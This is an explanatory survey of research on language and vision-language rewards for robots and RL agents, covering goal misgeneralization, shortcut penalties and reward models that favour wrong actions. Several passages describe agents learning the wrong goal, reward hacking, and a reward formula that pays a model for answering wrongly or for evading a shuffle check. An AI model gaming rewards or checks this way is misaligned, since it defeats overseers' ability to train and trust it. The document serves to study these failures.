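Hwang and colleagues simulated people with 242 different preferences and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two motions. Their method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that gave the reward model the instruction as an input, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, probably because one error in a mask can remove a number the reward depends on. The noise penalty was less sensitive to such errors.

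Vague instructions led to worse masks. When the instruction was just "Stay away" or "Table", only 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 79% for clear instructions. GPT-5 was then used to compare the demonstration with the shortest path and fill in the missing words, which it did correctly 76% of the time. This raised the share of correct marks to 71%, but the masks missed slightly more of the relevant numbers than they had with the vague instructions.

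On a real arm, the researchers used the learned reward to choose among recorded motions rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o's masks, the gap between the chosen motion and the best one was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier approach. The method needs a separate number for each thing it might ignore, and a camera image has no single number for "the wall". The nearest equivalent would be to repaint the wall in the image and penalise any resulting change in the reward.

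### Giving the agent the score while it acts

A language reward can also help after training, if the agent receives the score as an input. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, the Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP). ARP learns by imitating an expert's recorded actions, not by reinforcement learning, so nothing trains the agent to maximise the score.

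The method uses CLIP to score every image in the demonstrations against the instruction. For each step, it adds up the scores from that step to the end of the run. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the last few images and this remaining total. At test time, the agent starts with a target total and subtracts each new score. For example, if the target is 20 and the first image scores 0.25, the next remaining total is 19.75.

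The researchers tested ARP on the games in which Langosco and colleagues had found agents pursuing the wrong goal. In the CoinRun demonstrations, the coin was always at the far right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. With an unchanged CLIP model, ARP reached 63.32% of the success rate of an expert trained in the test levels, averaged over three runs. Tuning CLIP on the demonstrations raised this to 72.36%. An agent that received the instruction only as text did worse than both versions of ARP.

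The tuning had two parts. One made the score change smoothly as the expert approached the goal, and the other trained CLIP to predict the expert's actions, so that it would ignore backgrounds that don't affect them. Used alone, the first raised the result to 70.35% and the second gave 67.34%. Tuning on these demonstrations could have tied "coin" more closely to the end of the level, but the better test result suggests this wasn't the main effect.

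Two harder tests used objects and instructions that were absent from the demonstrations:

| Target in the test | Text only | ARP, unchanged CLIP | ARP, tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gem, after training on a yellow coin | 63.99% | 77.05% | 79.06% |
| Red diagonal line, after training on a yellow one | 21.21% | 33.33% | 38.38% |

In the second test, the maze also had a yellow gem and a red straight line. An agent that always went to one of the three objects at random would reach the right one a third of the time. The language reward helped, but most of the failures remained, and the best ARP agents scored only slightly above this random level and more than 60 points below the expert.

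It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the meaning of the words. The researchers replaced CLIP with a smaller model trained from scratch on the demonstrations, where coins always came at the end of the level. That model had little basis for telling "coin" from "end of the level", yet agents that used it scored 62.48% on the CoinRun test, about the same as agents that used unchanged CLIP. In two maze tests, they scored within four points of agents that used tuned CLIP. Some of the benefit may come simply from a signal that changes as the agent moves. Pretraining mattered more in the training levels, where agents that used the smaller model did much worse.

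In a robot task, the arm had to pick up a cup from a part of the table where the cup never appeared in the demonstrations. Tuned CLIP raised the success rate from 20.37% to 50.93%, while unchanged CLIP gave no clear gain. Kim and colleagues suggest that this task needs finer control than the games.

These results are consistent with the coin and the end of the level coinciding in training. ARP gives the agent new information in the test level, where they differ. A robot on the tiles that received a "red floor" score while driving could benefit in the same way, but it would need the vision-language model on board. A binding error would then affect its steering directly.

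Constant text can sometimes correct a shortcut too. Gerigk and colleagues traced how this happens in vision-language-action models by blocking the flow of information from the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. To see the effect, they compared the network's internal representation of the next action, $h$, with its average representations for two familiar cases:

$$m = \frac{\|h - c_{\text{task}}\| - \|h - c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\|}$$

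The average $c_{\text{task}}$ comes from scenes with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ from scenes with the same misleading cue. If $h$ is 1 unit from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 3 from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the two averages are 4 apart, $m$ is −0.5, which indicates that the robot will follow the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, $m$ correlated strongly with how often robots took the shortcut (rank correlation 0.83).

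Image information shifted the representation towards the misleading cue in the early layers of all three models examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the models more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction. The same instruction may therefore fix the problem in one model but have little effect in another.

### Feedback from a language model

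Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct an agent that had already started to learn the wrong goal. They trained a maze agent with the ordinary reward for reaching cheese, which appeared somewhere around the upper right corner. After two-thirds of the 75 million training steps, they paused training, gave 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo as grids of numbers, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's output included the fact that the training mazes didn't separate the cheese from its location.

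The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, recorded 158 runs and formed 1,800 pairs from them. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair. Because it favoured whichever run came second, they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences. They then returned the agent to the original mazes and used the reward model in place of the ordinary reward for the rest of training.

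When the experiment was repeated with different sizes of the region around the corner, the retrained agent reached moved cheese more often than an ordinary agent at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model had been trained on mazes where reaching the cheese and reaching the corner were different goals, but at size 1 it scored runs where they were the same, so it couldn't reward one more than the other.

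The researchers attribute the gains with larger regions to a penalty for heading to the corner when the cheese was near the corner but not in it. The ordinary reward gave such a run nothing, the same as any other unfinished run. An equal mix of the two rewards worked no better than the ordinary one for regions smaller than 4, probably because the penalties were too rare and too small relative to the 10 points for finding cheese.

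GPT-4 was 77% accurate at judging whether a run reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but could solve only 10% of mazes itself. The researchers see this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. But GPT-4 read exact grids of numbers, so it did not have to find the cheese in an image. The researchers also apparently trained only one agent of each kind per region size, so the pattern across sizes is more convincing than the gain at any one size.

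### How strong the penalty is, and when it starts

In the usual room, avoiding the wall and avoiding the red tiles earn the same reward, even if the penalty for red is ten times larger. A larger penalty can help if some training rooms separate the two cues. When the red tiles are moved in 1% of rooms, the robot loses an average of 0.08 points per run by avoiding the wall instead of the tiles at a penalty of 3 per tile, and 0.62 points at a penalty of 30.

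Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, varied the strength of a penalty aimed directly at a shortcut. Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B to answer multiple-choice questions about the order of events in videos. At each step, the program also showed the model the same video with its frames shuffled. If the model answered correctly both times, it had probably not used the order of events, so the program subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from its reward.

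The *shortcut score* below is the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling, measured on 640 separate questions. With five options, random answers would match about 20% of the time. The last column is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before shuffling and differently afterward, which can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shortcut score | Accuracy | Correct, and changed by shuffling |
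|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

A stronger penalty reduced use of the shortcut, but accuracy fell too. Xu's explanation is that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, but the reward formula suggests another possible cause. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 point, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, so the model gets more reward for answering wrongly. It can also avoid the penalty without following the events, by changing its answer whenever the frames look shuffled.

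The penalty's effect also depended on when it was added. Without a penalty, the shortcut score was between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then jumped to 0.91 within about a dozen steps. A second random seed produced nearly the same curve. With a penalty of 1 from the start, the score rose to 0.89 before falling. Xu also added the penalty for 50 steps at different points in an ordinary run. Adding it before the jump lowered the score to 0.60, while adding it well after the jump left the score between 0.78 and 0.88.

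The general lesson is to penalise a robot's suspected shortcut early, which fits the finding that agents retrained on a second goal keep preferences from the first. The equivalent penalty would compare the action the robot chooses from a camera image with the action it chooses from a copy with a different wall colour. Changing the wall colour separates the two cues, as shuffling the video does.

Xu's numbers are unlikely to carry over to robots, because Xu tested one model that answers questions about fixed videos, while a robot's actions determine what it sees next. A robot that ignores the wall at most steps could still take a wrong turn at one important step. Designers would also have to suspect that a wall affects the robot's actions before they would think to repaint it. The penalty would need to avoid the flaw in the reward formula, for instance by never making a wrong action worth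 more than a right one.

### Rewards that teach robots the wrong object

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a language reward and a visual shortcut together. They further trained simulated robot arms that could already do a task some of the time, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos against an instruction. The simulator separately recorded what the arms actually did.

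In one task, the robot had to open the middle of a set of drawers, and it sometimes opened the upper one instead. Before the extra training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. These are the changes in percentage points after training on different rewards:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
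| Simulator's record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a random success higher than a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The usual accuracy check, which compares successes with all failures, does not reveal this weakness. On that check, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. A designer who watched only the success rate would also think that Robometer was working.

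Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result about training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best such policy gives each outcome a new probability

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer attempts 0.55 and other failures 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the three start at 17%, 14% and 69%, they end at 31%, 23% and 46%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common although it scores less than success, because it takes the place of failures that score much lower.

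In the other task, which used a colour description, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy had its own shortcut of choosing a cube by its position. Here, stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the right cube, so training should favour the decoy only if it scored higher than the right cube. The researchers used the starting policy's attempts to predict that training would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. Training removed the error in the other two.

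The same reward model corrected a preference for position in two arrangements and made it much worse in a third. All three arrangements separated the named cube from its position to some degree, but correcting the preference also required the reward to rank the two cubes correctly in each arrangement.

To fix this, the researchers edit the video before scoring it. A program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the frames again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the edited video shows no drawer opening. Training on these scores raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9. In tests on a real arm, with 120 attempts per reward, robots trained on the original scores opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those trained on scores from the edited videos.

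The remedy needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and a reliable list of the objects named in the instruction. It would also do little for a floor, since the robot doesn't move the tiles or the wall. The equivalent for the tiles is to repaint everything except the floor in a neutral colour before scoring the image.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train an agent from scratch on a colour description scored by a vision-language model and then separate the colour from its usual place or object. Luo and colleagues started with robots that already had the skill and tested them in the same kinds of scene they trained in. Hill and colleagues separated colour from shape but used exact rewards. The study of wall colours also used an exact reward, which did not involve colour.

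A suitable experiment could use the tiled rooms and a policy that receives only camera images. In training, the red tiles would always be in the bottom row beside a red wall, except in a chosen share of rooms, such as 0%, 1% or 10%, where the tiles, the row and the wall colour would vary independently. The reward for "red floor is bad" could come from the simulator's exact record, a vision-language model that scores the whole image, or the same model scoring only the tile under the robot. Every reward would use the same step penalty and goal bonus, and the designer would adjust the red penalties so that the detour is worthwhile in the usual room.

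The test rooms would include every combination of the three cues. For each run, the experimenter would record the route, the exact reward and the vision-language model's reward. The argument so far leads to these predictions:

| Reward | Rooms that separate the cues | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | A mix of policies that varies with the random seed |
| Exact | 10% | Most agents avoid red tiles |
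| Model scores the whole image | 10% | Agents follow whichever cue the model scores most strongly |
| Model scores only the tile | 10% | Close to the exact reward, if the crop is right |

Scoring the test pictures before training would show which cue the vision-language model responds to. The experimenter could then write down a prediction for each room, as Luo and colleagues did for the cubes. If agents avoided the wall even though the model scored the tiles correctly, the problem would lie in what the agents learned, whereas if the model's scores depended on the wall, the problem would lie in the reward.

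Another group of agents would test the effect of the words alone. The experimenter would replace "red floor is bad" with "the row beside the red wall is bad" in rooms where the red floor is always the row beside the red wall. If the experimenter computed both rewards exactly and used the same random seeds, the rewards would be identical at every step, so the agents should be identical too. If a vision-language model computed the rewards instead, the two sentences would produce somewhat different scores, and any difference between the agents would have to come from how those scores affected learning.

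The experiment should also include a version that draws the agent towards a feature, such as "the red mat is good", with the mat always in the far corner during training. The test would move the red mat elsewhere, put a blue mat in the corner, and add a red bucket. An agent that goes to the blue mat has learned the location, and one that goes to the bucket has learned the colour but not the object. An agent that reaches nothing has lost its skill, and the experimenter should count that result separately.

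Results can vary with the random seed, so each group needs many agents. About 40 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of agents that avoid red tiles. Testing each of three rewards with each of three shares of separating rooms requires nine groups, or 360 agents. This would take 240 hours on one graphics processor at 40 minutes per agent, the time Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed for their small mazes, plus the time to score the images.
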